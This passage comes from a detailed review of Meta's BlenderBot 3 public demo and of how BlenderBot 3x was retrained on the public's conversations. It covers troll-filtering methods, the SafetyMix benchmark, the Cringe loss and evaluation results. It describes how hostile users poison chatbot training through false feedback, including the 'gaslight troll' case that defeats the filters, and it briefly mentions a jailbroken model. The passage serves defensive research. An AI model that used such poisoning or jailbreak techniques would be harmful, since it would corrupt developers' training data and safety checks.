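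Releasing the data was unusual, because companies that run commercial chatbots rarely share their users' conversations. The release depended on the consent Meta had asked for at the start. Meta also used software to remove identifying details from the conversations. Shuster and colleagues had already released the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, for anyone to download. Researchers had to apply for access to the largest version.

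The data has no conversations with children or with people outside the United States. Meyer, who was in Berlin and couldn't try the bot, suggested that the geographic restriction spared Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime. But he warned that it could give later products an American bias. A chatbot that learned only from these users would learn little about which subjects people elsewhere find offensive or want to discuss.

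The release also leaves out the conversations that users chose not to share, and Xu and colleagues don't say how many there were. People were probably more likely to withhold a conversation about their health or marriage than one in which they tried to make the bot swear. If so, the release makes the public look less serious than it was. It also can't include the views of people who read the terms and left.

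It is unclear when the demo ended. Meta used it to test BlenderBot 3x with a model trained on data up to 17 November 2022, so it was still running after that date. The project page still describes the demo as live.

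## Filtering out users who give false feedback

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline after sixteen hours and more than 93,000 tweets, including one that read "Hitler was right". According to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had told each other about a feature that made Tay repeat whatever they wrote. Repeating a sentence on request isn't learning, but IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) claims that Tay also absorbed hostile users' language and used it unprompted. It cites Tay's reply to someone who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, which was that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". This is weak evidence, because Microsoft had trained Tay on public data that could have contained similar remarks.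 Microsoft first told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016), but a day later it blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. The BBC's *Tay* notes that Microsoft did not describe the vulnerability. It is therefore still unclear how much Tay learned from its users.

Shuster and colleagues cite Tay as an example of what can go wrong when a bot learns from the public. Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 in batches, so users could not have corrupted it within hours. False ratings could still enter the next version, but retraining in batches gives developers time to look for them first. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a companion to the BlenderBot 3 report, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several ways to find them. Checking a user's whole record usually worked better than checking each message alone, but it failed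 when only hostile users had labelled a certain kind of message.

### Simulated helpers and trolls

Their benchmark, SafetyMix, is a simulation in which the researchers know which labels are false. The task is to train a classifier that separates safe messages from unsafe ones, such as insults. The messages come from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers, about 10% of them unsafe. For half of the pool, the crowdworkers had to write messages that would be hard for a classifier to label correctly, such as an insult without swear words.

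The users are invented, and each gets about ten messages, labelled the way that kind of user would label them. One run uses 200 messages for training, from about 20 users, and 24 more for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). Ju and colleagues kept the sets this small because larger ones would have made the task too easy.

| Simulated user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
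| Helper | Ordinary | All correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | All "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | All "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe | All "safe" |

Each test uses an equal mix of helpers and one kind of troll. With the basic troll, 40% of all labels are false. Ju and colleagues test the trained classifier on 1,000 ordinary messages with correct labels, 100 of them unsafe. They score it by balanced accuracy, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%, not 10%.

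The error rate rises steadily with the share of false labels and reaches about 50% when half the labels are false. This is expected, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which messages are safe.

### From single messages to a user's record

The filters all start with cross-validation. The team divides the training messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeat this for every part, so each message gets a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. If most labels are correct, most predictions should be too, so a label that differs from its prediction is suspect.

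There are several ways to act on these disagreements:

- Removal by message drops every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. A variant keeps the message and reverses its label.
- Removal by user drops everything from a user whose share of disagreements is above a set limit.
- The combined method drops the worst users, then drops the suspicious messages of everyone else.
- The soft score, which Ju and colleagues call Soft PURR, judges each message partly by the same user's other messages.

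They also tested an older method, soft bootstrapping, which keeps all the data and trains the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and its own current prediction.

The soft score of a message $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x)\setminus x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the message's trustworthiness, $U(x)\setminus x$ is the set of the same user's other messages, and $g$ is their average trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is the probability that the cross-validation classifier gives to the label the user chose:

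$$f(x) = y\,p + (1-y)(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if they marked it safe, and $p$ is the predicted probability that it is unsafe. The filter removes messages that score below a threshold. The threshold and $\alpha$ are adjustable. When $\alpha = 1$, the user's record has no effect.

Suppose Ann and Ben each mark a message like "You people never learn" as safe, and the classifier thinks it is unsafe with probability 0.55. Both labels then have a trustworthiness of 0.45. Ann's nine other messages average 0.85 and Ben's average 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5:

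| | This message | Other messages | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | Keep |
| Ben | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 | Remove |

Removal by message would drop both labels, although Ann's is probably honest. The soft score can also keep a label from Ben. If one of his other labels has a trustworthiness of 0.90, the remaining nine average 0.25, and the 0.90 label gets a soft score of 0.575 and stays. Removal by user would discard it with the rest.

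### What filtering gained and what it cost

The table gives error rates averaged over ten runs, except for soft bootstrapping and the soft score, which are averaged over five. The last row gives the classifier's error rate if the developer could identify and remove all the hostile data.

| Method | Helpers only | Troll | Master troll | Lazy troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Gaslight troll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
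| Standard training | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Reversing suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 20% | 11% | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| Removal by message | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Removal by user | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Combined method | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
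| Hostile data known and removed | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

With basic trolls, the error rate was 31% with standard training, 19% with removal by message and 12% with the combined method. The combined method did at least as well as every other filter except against gaslight trolls. Removal by user alone was worse than removal by message against basic trolls, because it discards the 20% of labels that these trolls get right and keeps the false labels of any troll it misses.

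The filters also discarded many correct labels. Against basic trolls, the combined method removed 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. In a set of 200 messages with 80 false labels, that means removing about 66 false labels and 57 correct ones. The share of false labels falls from 40% to about 18%, but the classifier has only 77 messages left to learn from. It still did much better with filtering, which suggests that false labels did more harm than missing ones.

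When all the users were honest, filtering raised error from 4% to 5% with removal by message or the combined method, because the filters misclassified some honest labels as false. That increase is worth accepting for protection against an audience in which half the users are hostile. Ju and colleagues did not report how the filters perform with a smaller share of trolls, where the case for using them is less obvious. The results also come without margins of error, and with about 20 users in a run, catching one more troll could change them a lot, so a difference like 12% against 15% may not mean much.

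Removing a persistent liar also wastes information. If a troll reverses 80% of labels, the opposite of each label is right 80% of the time. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this by learning a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each person $k$ who compares pairs of behaviours. The probability that this person prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k (R_i - R_j)\big)$$

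where $R$ is the score that a shared reward model gives each behaviour, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive $\alpha_k$ means the model trusts the person, a value near zero means it ignores them, and a negative value means it reverses their verdicts. However, reversing every score and every trust value at once would fit the data equally well, so the method needs a reliable majority to settle which side is telling the truth. With such a majority, it chose correctly in about 99% of synthetic tests. Hosseini and colleagues tried it on simulated control tasks, not on conversations.

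### When only the trolls label a kind of message

Gaslight trolls supply only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all safe. In this case, every method that removed or reversed labels raised the classifier's error from 21% to between 28% and 38%. Soft bootstrapping left it at 21%.

The cross-check fails because no helper has labelled a subtle insult. Helpers in SafetyMix write only ordinary messages, so every subtle insult in the data comes from a troll and is labelled "safe". The classifier that checks one troll's labels has learned from the other trolls that subtle insults are safe, so it predicts the same false label. Looking at the troll's record doesn't help either, because a user whose false labels all pass the check appears honest.

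A classifier trained on many unsafe messages labeled safe may also predict that a plainly unsafe message is safe, even when a helper has correctly labeled it unsafe. The filter would then remove a correct example that the final classifier badly needs. The detection figures fit this explanation, since removal by message found only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct.

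Removal by user had the worst error rate of all, 38%, even though it found 63% of the false labels and removed no correct ones. Ju and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that the validation set also contained trolls' labels, so the team may have chosen settings based on partly false data.

Users sometimes give positive feedback on harmful replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes a logged conversation in which a user praised a model after jailbreaking it (getting around its safety training). A developer who treated all positive feedback as a sign of quality would train the next model to give more replies like these.

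A better filter may not solve this problem. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers raters who are honest on most subjects but biased on a few, where they outnumber the honest raters. Suppose most raters call a certain kind of message safe and a minority call it unsafe. The ratings could look the same whichever group was right, so they can't be used on their own to determine which one is. Any method that relies only on ratings will keep making mistakes at a constant rate in at least one of the two cases, however much feedback it collects. In the gaslight test, there was not even an honest minority on subtle insults.

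Their remedy is to check a small random share of cases against a trusted answer and learn from these audits when to believe each rater. The part of their upper bound on total losses that depends on audits grows as $\sqrt{T/p}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $p$ is the chance of auditing each one, so halving that part takes four times as many audits. In simulation, the method found the right answers even when 80% of raters were hostile, whereas taking the median rating did worse than using the ratings without protection. For a chatbot developer, an audit could mean paying trusted people to label a small sample of users' messages, as long as the sample includes the subtle ones.

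### A check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested how well the filters found bad responses among 527 messages that people had written in 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided.

For this test, the team used an existing safety classifier, trained on crowdworkers' messages and Wikipedia comments. They treated its estimate that a message was safe as the message's trustworthiness. They compared this estimate alone with the soft score, which also uses the same person's other messages. The soft score found bad messages more accurately at several settings of $\alpha$. The paper plots the improvement as curves but doesn't give a single figure for it.

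This supports the idea that people who write one bad message tend to write others. But the test contained no false feedback, because these people had not labelled anything. Ju and colleagues liken the test to the gaslight case by treating every message as if its author had marked it safe. An important difference is that the safety classifier had learned from other people's labels, so the BlenderBot 3 users couldn't corrupt it.

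The test also treated any bad response as trolling, although most of the public's bad messages to BlenderBot 3 were not rude or inappropriate. A safety classifier isn't designed to detect messages that are merely off topic or ignore the bot. A rude message also doesn't prove that its author's ratings are false. Complaints that a reply was off topic or nonsensical were just as reliable in adversarial conversations as in others, so removing every abusive user would have discarded some useful feedback.

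Because researchers control which labels are false in SafetyMix, they can use it to see how a filter fails, as they did with gaslight trolls, but not to predict how many trolls a public chatbot will attract or what they will do. Half the users in its tests were hostile, while about a quarter of BlenderBot 3's conversations counted as adversarial. Ju and colleagues expect the mix of users to vary between deployments and point to XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, which ran on technology similar to Tay's without a comparable disaster.

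The simulation also overestimates how much a developer would know about each user. Ten labels are enough to judge a user by, but BlenderBot 3 received only about one rating for every two conversations, so most users would have had one rating or none. A developer could judge these users by what they wrote instead, but might mistake rudeness for dishonesty.

Another difficulty is that people often disagree honestly about whether a joke is offensive. A filter that removes users for disagreeing with its predictions could exclude a group whose standards differ from the majority's. Tests on SafetyMix would not reveal this, because every message in the benchmark has one correct label.

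Ju and colleagues trained a safety classifier only once in each run and never retrained a chatbot on the filtered data. They note that errors might grow over repeated rounds of collection and retraining, or might correct themselves. Real trolls could also change their behaviour once a filter started to catch them, which the simulated trolls never do. Meta later tested filtering on users' actual ratings when it built the reward model for BlenderBot 3x.

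## BlenderBot 3x: retraining on the public's conversations

Xu and colleagues built BlenderBot 3x by retraining BlenderBot 3 on the conversations it had with the public between August and November 2022. Crowdworkers accepted 94.4% of the new model's messages, up from 85.3%, and members of the public also liked its messages more often. The choice of which messages to learn from seems to have depended more on paid crowdworkers' judgments than on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

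### From a few ratings to millions of labels

Because users' ratings were sparse and often doubtful, the team trained a reward model that could judge every message, rated or not. The method has five steps:

1. Train the reward model on human verdicts, so that it can label a message good or bad.
2. Use it to label the bot's messages in the saved conversations, of which there were about 2.8 million.
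3. Fine-tune the chatbot towards the good messages and away from the bad ones, while also training on its original datasets.
4. Have the retrained chatbot write new replies to the saved conversations, and label those with the reward model.
5. Add the new replies to the training data and fine-tune again.

The last two steps can be repeated without users. BlenderBot 3x went through three rounds of training on the same batch of conversations, but only one cycle of retraining and redeployment. LIGHT's developers, by contrast, gave players new bots between rounds.

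### How well the reward model judged messages

The team had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from organic users, all on bot messages, and crowdworkers' judgments of 22,928 messages, some of them written by people. It trained classifiers with about 400 million parameters on different mixtures of this data. It then tested them on messages on which all three crowdworkers had agreed, and separately on an older set of safe and unsafe messages.

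| Verdicts used for training | Agreement with crowdworkers | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' verdicts | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' verdicts and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' verdicts, ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The filter was removal by user, one of the methods Ju and colleagues had tried on simulated trolls, and it helped a little. Adding filtered ratings to the crowdworkers' verdicts gained a further 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, since that is at most about seven messages in a test set of no more than about 1,800.

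The classifier's 80.7% accuracy is hard to judge because Xu and colleagues don't describe the mix of good and bad messages in the test set. Judging by the acceptance rates in the earlier analysis, about 69% of the messages that crowdworkers labelled were good. If the test set had the same mix, a classifier that always answered "good" would have scored about 69%. However, the paper lists 50% as the accuracy with no training data, which suggests a more even mix.

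Each crowdworker verdict was far more useful than a user rating. In a second experiment, 1,931 crowdworker verdicts gave 82.5% accuracy, while about 80,000 user ratings gave 80.7%. Even if three crowdworkers judged each message, that makes about 5,800 paid judgments, which still did better than 80,000 free ones. Adding the user ratings helped when paid verdicts were scarce, raising accuracy from 82.5% to 83.8%, but with 19,312 paid verdicts it raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

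This test favours the crowdworkers because it treats their judgements as correct. A classifier that had learned from users to reject false statements would be marked wrong whenever the crowdworkers had missed the error.

Users' dislikes, even when unreliable, can also help a developer choose which messages to send to paid annotators. Crowdworkers judged about 9,600 messages that users had already rated, including every message marked inappropriate. About 6,700 of these had a thumbs down, and based on the crowdworkers' acceptance rates, about 3,300 of those were bad. A random sample of 6,700 messages would have contained roughly 1,200 bad ones.

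Meta kept similar roles for annotators and users in a later commercial system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that learned mainly from trained annotators' preferences, with predictions of users' reactions as a supplement.

For most of the BlenderBot 3x experiments, the team used the reward model in the last row. It was slightly less accurate on general quality but much better at detecting unsafe messages. A version with 3 billion parameters was slightly more accurate (87.8% and 98.9%) but slower, which matters when there are millions of messages to label.

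### Pushing the model away from a bad reply

Training on replies labeled "good" is ordinary fine-tuning. For bad replies, the team used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs and colleagues had developed and tested on the FITS data.

A simpler method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of each token in a bad reply. Because the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, this raises the probability of other tokens, and the method doesn't ensure that those are good. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repeats an earlier warning that rare or poor tokens may become more likely. The Cringe loss addresses this by choosing a specific token to promote in place of the bad one.

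At each position in a reply, the model gives every possible token $v$ a score $s_v$. In ordinary training, the loss for a correct token $x$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_x}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

which falls as $x$ pulls ahead of the rest of the vocabulary. For a bad token there is no known correct answer, so the method draws a substitute from the model's $k$ highest-scoring other tokens, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn. It then applies the same formula as if the vocabulary contained only two tokens, the bad one with score $s^-$ and the drawn one with score $s^+$, and the drawn one were correct:

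$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}} = \log\left(1+e^{\,s^--s^+}\right)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^+}$ gives the right-hand side. Its slope is $\sigma(s^--s^+)$ with respect to the bad token's score and $-\sigma(s^--s^+)$ with respect to the alternative's, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training therefore pushes the bad token's score down and the alternative's up equally strongly. The size of this push is close to 1 when the bad token's score is far above the alternative's and approaches 0 as it falls far below.

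Suppose a user writes that she has just adopted a puppy, and the bot asks, "How old is your car?" In this invented example, the reward model labels the reply bad, and "car" has a score of 3.0. With $k=3$, the possible alternatives are:

| Alternative | Score | Chance of being drawn | Penalty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 55% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| puppy | 1.5 | 33% | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| son | 0.5 | 12% | 2.58 | 0.92 |

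If the method draws "dog", the penalty is $\log(1+e^{3-2})=1.31$. If later training lowers the score of "car" to 1.0 and raises that of "dog" to 3.0, the same draw gives a penalty of only 0.13. But the method will sometimes draw "son", which is no better than "car", and promote it more strongly than it would "dog". Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the loss assumes a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. That assumption was safer for BlenderBot 3 than for the self-feeding chatbot.

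The loss also penalises "How", "old", "is" and "your", although nothing is wrong with them, because the label applies to the whole message. DIRECTOR had the same weakness. Presumably the harm is limited because these words also appear in many good replies.

The total loss is the ordinary loss on good replies plus $\alpha$ times the Cringe loss on bad ones, where $\alpha$ is a weight the developer chooses. Adding the Cringe loss to an existing model requires only a small change to the training code.

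The method needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, which a thumbs up or down provides. Comparisons between two replies to the same message seem to teach a model more. Xu, Lee and colleagues adapted the loss to such pairs, applying it in full when the model assigns the two replies about the same probability or favors the worse one, and phasing it out once the better reply is much more likely. On a benchmark of general instructions, a language model preferred the resulting answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the original loss, which was given the same pairs as separate good and bad examples. This comparison is unfair to the original loss, because the worse reply in a pair is labeled bad even though it may be decent. BlenderBot 3x could not have used the pairwise version on users' ratings as they stood, because a thumbs down on a public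 chat page comes without a better reply to compare.

### What each kind of data added

To compare ways of using the conversations, the team retrained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, which takes much less compute than retraining the full-size one. The two automatic measures were the share of the model's replies that the reward model labelled good and the word-overlap F1 between the model's replies and ones written by members of the research lab. In the table, every row from the third onwards also includes the public datasets in the second row.

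| Added to training | Reward model: good | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All of the public's messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All of the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot's messages with users' ratings | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Bot's messages that the main reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
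| Bot's messages, good and bad, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The last row of the table in the BlenderBot 3x report gives 94.5%, but the text gives 90.4% for the same result. The text probably repeats the figure from the row above by mistake, since it calls this result the best and one round had already reached 90.4%.

Training the model to imitate the public made it worse on both measures, unlike training it to imitate LIGHT's players. This might be expected, since many of the public's messages were of poor quality. The test also covered only the bot's side of the conversation.

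Training on all the bot's own messages barely helped, because it reinforced both good and bad ones. Training only on messages that users had rated also had limited success. It raised the reward model's score by 2.2 points over the second row but lowered F1 by more than a point.

The same ratings were much more useful when they were first used to train a reward model. A classifier trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could label every bot message, and training the chatbot on those labels raised the score to 89.5%. A reward model can also average out careless ratings. If 50 people like sensible answers to a certain kind of question and 10 dislike them, a chatbot trained directly on the ratings will learn from all 60, while the classifier will probably label every such answer good.

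How much the negative examples helped depends on the measure. By the reward model's score, most of the improvement came from leaving out bad messages (84.2% to 90.3%), and the Cringe loss added only 0.1 points. By F1, leaving out bad messages had almost no effect (16.63 to 16.64), and the Cringe loss accounted for nearly all of the gain. Xu and colleagues found that the two measures generally rose and fell together across their models, but here the gains on each came mainly from different parts of the method.

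The self-feeding chatbot had become much worse when it learned from its own messages, even with a classifier to screen them. BlenderBot 3x had better material, since crowdworkers accepted 83% of BlenderBot 3's messages in the public's conversations. Its classifier was also trained on direct judgments of messages, while the earlier one inferred quality from the partner's reaction. Hancock and colleagues had also measured how well their bot predicted what people say, rather than how well it wrote replies that people accept. In the small-scale tests, the 3-billion-parameter model may also have benefited from the source of its training data, because the messages came mostly from the deployed 175-billion-parameter version and it was partly learning from the best of them.

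### Users' ratings or paid verdicts?

Users' ratings alone seem to have been enough for a good part of the improvement. Labels based on those ratings gave a 6.6-point improvement over the second row, compared with 7.5 points for the main reward model's labels. On F1, they gave 0.49 points, about two fifths of the main reward model's 1.19. A developer with no budget for annotation could therefore have made some progress.

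The team did not directly test whether users' ratings added anything to the paid annotation. The main reward model learned from both, and the team did not retrain a chatbot with labels based on crowdworkers' verdicts alone. The accuracy tests suggest that the difference would have been small, because adding 80,000 ratings barely improved a classifier already trained on 19,000 paid verdicts.

The conversations themselves are harder to replace. The team used the same Cringe loss to train on the public datasets in the second row, which included the negative examples from FITS and other material with good and bad replies, but this didn't help. Xu and colleagues suspect that this data was too different from what the public talked about. The ablations probably mean that users' conversations were more useful than their ratings, provided that someone else was paid to judge a sample of the results.

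### The reward model as teacher and examiner

In the last three rows of the table, the same reward model selected the training examples and scored the results. A chatbot trained on replies that a classifier rates as good will produce more replies that the classifier rates as good, including some it rates wrongly. The jump from 90.4% to 94.5% in the second round is therefore weak evidence that the replies improved. F1, which is calculated without the reward model, rose by only 0.28.

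The 89.5% score for labels based on users' ratings is slightly more trustworthy, because the model used for evaluation was different from the one used to guide training. The two models were not fully independent, though, since both were trained on users' ratings.

When the team moved on to the full-size chatbot and examined its errors after the first round, it found that the reward model missed some poor replies, such as ones with repeated phrases or characters or without correct punctuation. The team added hand-written rules to catch them and began to use a label only when the classifier was more than 80% confident.

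Meta's character chatbots later showed that a reward model's scores can diverge from users' behaviour. In version 12, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, its highest figure for any version, but Nie and colleagues report that the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

A chatbot that scores better on the signal it was trained on may really have improved. Adolphs and colleagues used one safety classifier both to label training examples and to score the results. A second round of training raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9% according to that classifier, and from 97.5% to 99.9% according to Perspective, a separate tool for detecting toxic language. BlenderBot 3x needed a similar independent check, and human judges provided one for general quality.

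### Teaching the model when to change the subject

Xu and colleagues first retrained BlenderBot 3's separate safety classifier on labelled messages from the public demo. Its F1 for finding unsafe messages in that data rose from 51 to 98. Its performance hardly changed on three of four older test sets, but it fell from 86 to 79 on the fourth, which consists of messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier. This drop matters because some of the chatbot's users also try to fool its classifier.

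The team also wanted the chatbot itself to avoid unsafe replies, so that the classifier would rarely have to step in. It tried several methods on the 3-billion-parameter model:

- **Bad examples only.** The Cringe loss pushes the model away from unsafe messages that the bot had sent.
- **One safe reply.** The team replaces each unsafe message in the training data with a stock line saying that the subject seems sensitive and asking to talk about something else.
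- **Varied safe replies.** The stock line mentions something from the user's last message and comes in several wordings.
- **Varied safe replies, with limits.** The model also gets the stock lines as bad examples in harmless conversations, so that it learns when not to use them.

The team tested the models at four difficulty levels. At level 0, the original safety classifier had flagged nothing in the whole conversation. At levels 1 and 2 it had flagged at least 1% of messages, and at level 3 at least 5%. Levels 2 and 3 also used only points in a conversation where the reward model had rated BlenderBot 3's original reply as bad. The last four columns show the share of new replies that the updated classifier classified as safe.

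| Training | Reward model: good | F1 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| General training on good and bad messages | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Plus bad examples only | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| Plus one safe reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
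| Plus varied safe replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied safe replies, with limits | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| The same, plus bad examples | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

General training did not make the chatbot safer, although unsafe messages were among those the reward model was meant to reject. At level 3, the safety figure fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, but this drop could be chance if only 500 replies were tested per level. That sample size would fit the safety figures, which are all multiples of 0.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to judge many things besides safety, and that some unsafe messages may have been mistakenly included among the good examples.

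Training on bad examples alone barely improved safety and made the model much worse at conversation. Its replies were often incoherent. The Cringe loss trained it to avoid bad replies on sensitive subjects, but the model had too few examples of good ones.

Using a single stock reply solved the safety problem but badly hurt the chatbot's quality, because the chatbot began to give that reply in conversations that didn't call for it. Varying the reply restored most of the lost quality. Teaching the model when not to use it restored nearly all of the rest, while safety stayed above 99% at every level.

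These figures come from the team's own classifier, which had also picked out the unsafe messages for training. The larger worry is that the classifier always counts a stock line that changes the subject as safe, even though it is a poor answer to someone who mentions a racist insult because they want to talk about having received it. Level 3 surely contains some conversations like that as well as many hostile ones, and changing the subject gets a perfect safety score in both.

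Xu and colleagues say in their public summary that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses in challenging situations. All their figures for such situations come from the 3-billion-parameter models. For the full-size model, they describe using the updated safety classifier to help label the training data, but they don't mention the stock replies or report any test on hostile conversations.

### How crowdworkers judged the full-size model

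For the final comparison, the team started again from OPT-175B, the language model underlying BlenderBot 3, and trained it on BlenderBot 3's original datasets together with the labelled conversations. The team left out good examples from users who had written unsafe messages and cleaned up the text, for instance by correcting capitalization.

The team then had each chatbot reply to 213 of the public's conversations, and crowdworkers judged the replies. The team had not used these conversations for the reward model, and their contexts counted as safe.

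| Crowdworkers' verdict | BlenderBot 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (BlenderBot 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ignores the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

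The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of replies, but one model's figure of 0.2% implies that it wrote at least 400. If the other models wrote about as many, the overall difference is too large to be chance. The changes from one round to the next are less certain.

The early gains came from the bot staying on topic. After one round, it went off topic or ignored the user about half as often, but wrote slightly more nonsense. Nonsense fell below its original level only in the third round, after the team added its hand-written rules and raised the threshold for labels. The team made these changes alongside the extra rounds, so the table doesn't show how much the extra rounds alone would have helped.

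These human judgments are a much better test than the reward model's score, but most of the reward model's training data came from crowdworkers doing the same task. The 94.4% therefore shows that the training achieved its aim of satisfying judges like these. Tidier text may also explain some of their approval, since the team had corrected capitalization in the training data and screened out badly punctuated replies.

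The crowdworkers also judged single replies to conversations that people had held with the old bot. None of these conversations included BlenderBot 3x's own earlier messages, so the crowdworkers could not have noticed if it had a habit like asking the same question every few turns.

Using a newer language model did not produce the same result. The team fine-tuned two versions of Llama, which Meta had released in early 2023, on BlenderBot 3's original datasets. Crowdworkers accepted 72.3% of replies from the 30-billion-parameter version and 75.8% from the 65-billion-parameter version. Both were much smaller than BlenderBot 3, and Xu and colleagues point out that OPT's training data included Reddit discussions, while Llama's did not focus on dialogue. The team didn't train either Llama model on the public's conversations, so it is unknown whether they would have improved as much.

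### What organic users thought

In the strongest test, the team put BlenderBot 3x in the public demo and compared users' ratings of it with their ratings of BlenderBot 3, over 957 conversations in total. Both models had the updated safety classifier. Users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

Xu and colleagues give no margins of error, but one can estimate them. If each model had half of the conversations and sent about 12 messages in each, as in the earlier logs, it sent about 5,700 messages in total. If every message also had the same independent chance of a rating, the 95% margins would be as follows.

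| Users' reaction | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x | Change in points | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 2.12% | 3.47% | +1.35 | ±0.60 |
| Dislike, all reasons | 1.63% | 1.40% | −0.23 | ±0.45 |
| Off topic | 0.67% | 0.30% | −0.37 | ±0.25 |
| Inappropriate | 0.15% | 0.07% | −0.08 | ±0.12 |
| Nonsensical | 0.38% | 0.52% | +0.14 | ±0.24 |
| Repetitive | 0.15% | 0.26% | +0.11 | ±0.17 |
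| Other | 0.29% | 0.26% | −0.03 | ±0.19 |

On these assumptions, the rise in likes is much larger than chance would be likely to produce, but the fall in dislikes could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because ratings come in clusters. Most people rate nothing, and those who do rate tend to rate several messages. Later conversations on the demo also seem to have been shorter, and with only four bot messages in each, the margin for likes would be about ±1.0 even before allowing for clustering. The increase in likes is probably real, but it is less certain than the improvement that crowdworkers found.

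The ratio of likes to dislikes also favors BlenderBot 3x, which received 2.5 likes for every dislike, while BlenderBot 3 again received 1.3. This ratio is a fairer comparison than the like rate if one model happened to get more users who rate messages often. But it can't correct for every difference between the two groups of users, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether they assigned users to the models at random.

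Among the reasons for disliking a message, only the fall in "off topic" is large enough to distinguish from noise. Crowdworkers had also found a large drop in off-topic replies, and they had agreed with users more often on "off topic" than on any other complaint. So the bot very likely got better at staying on topic.

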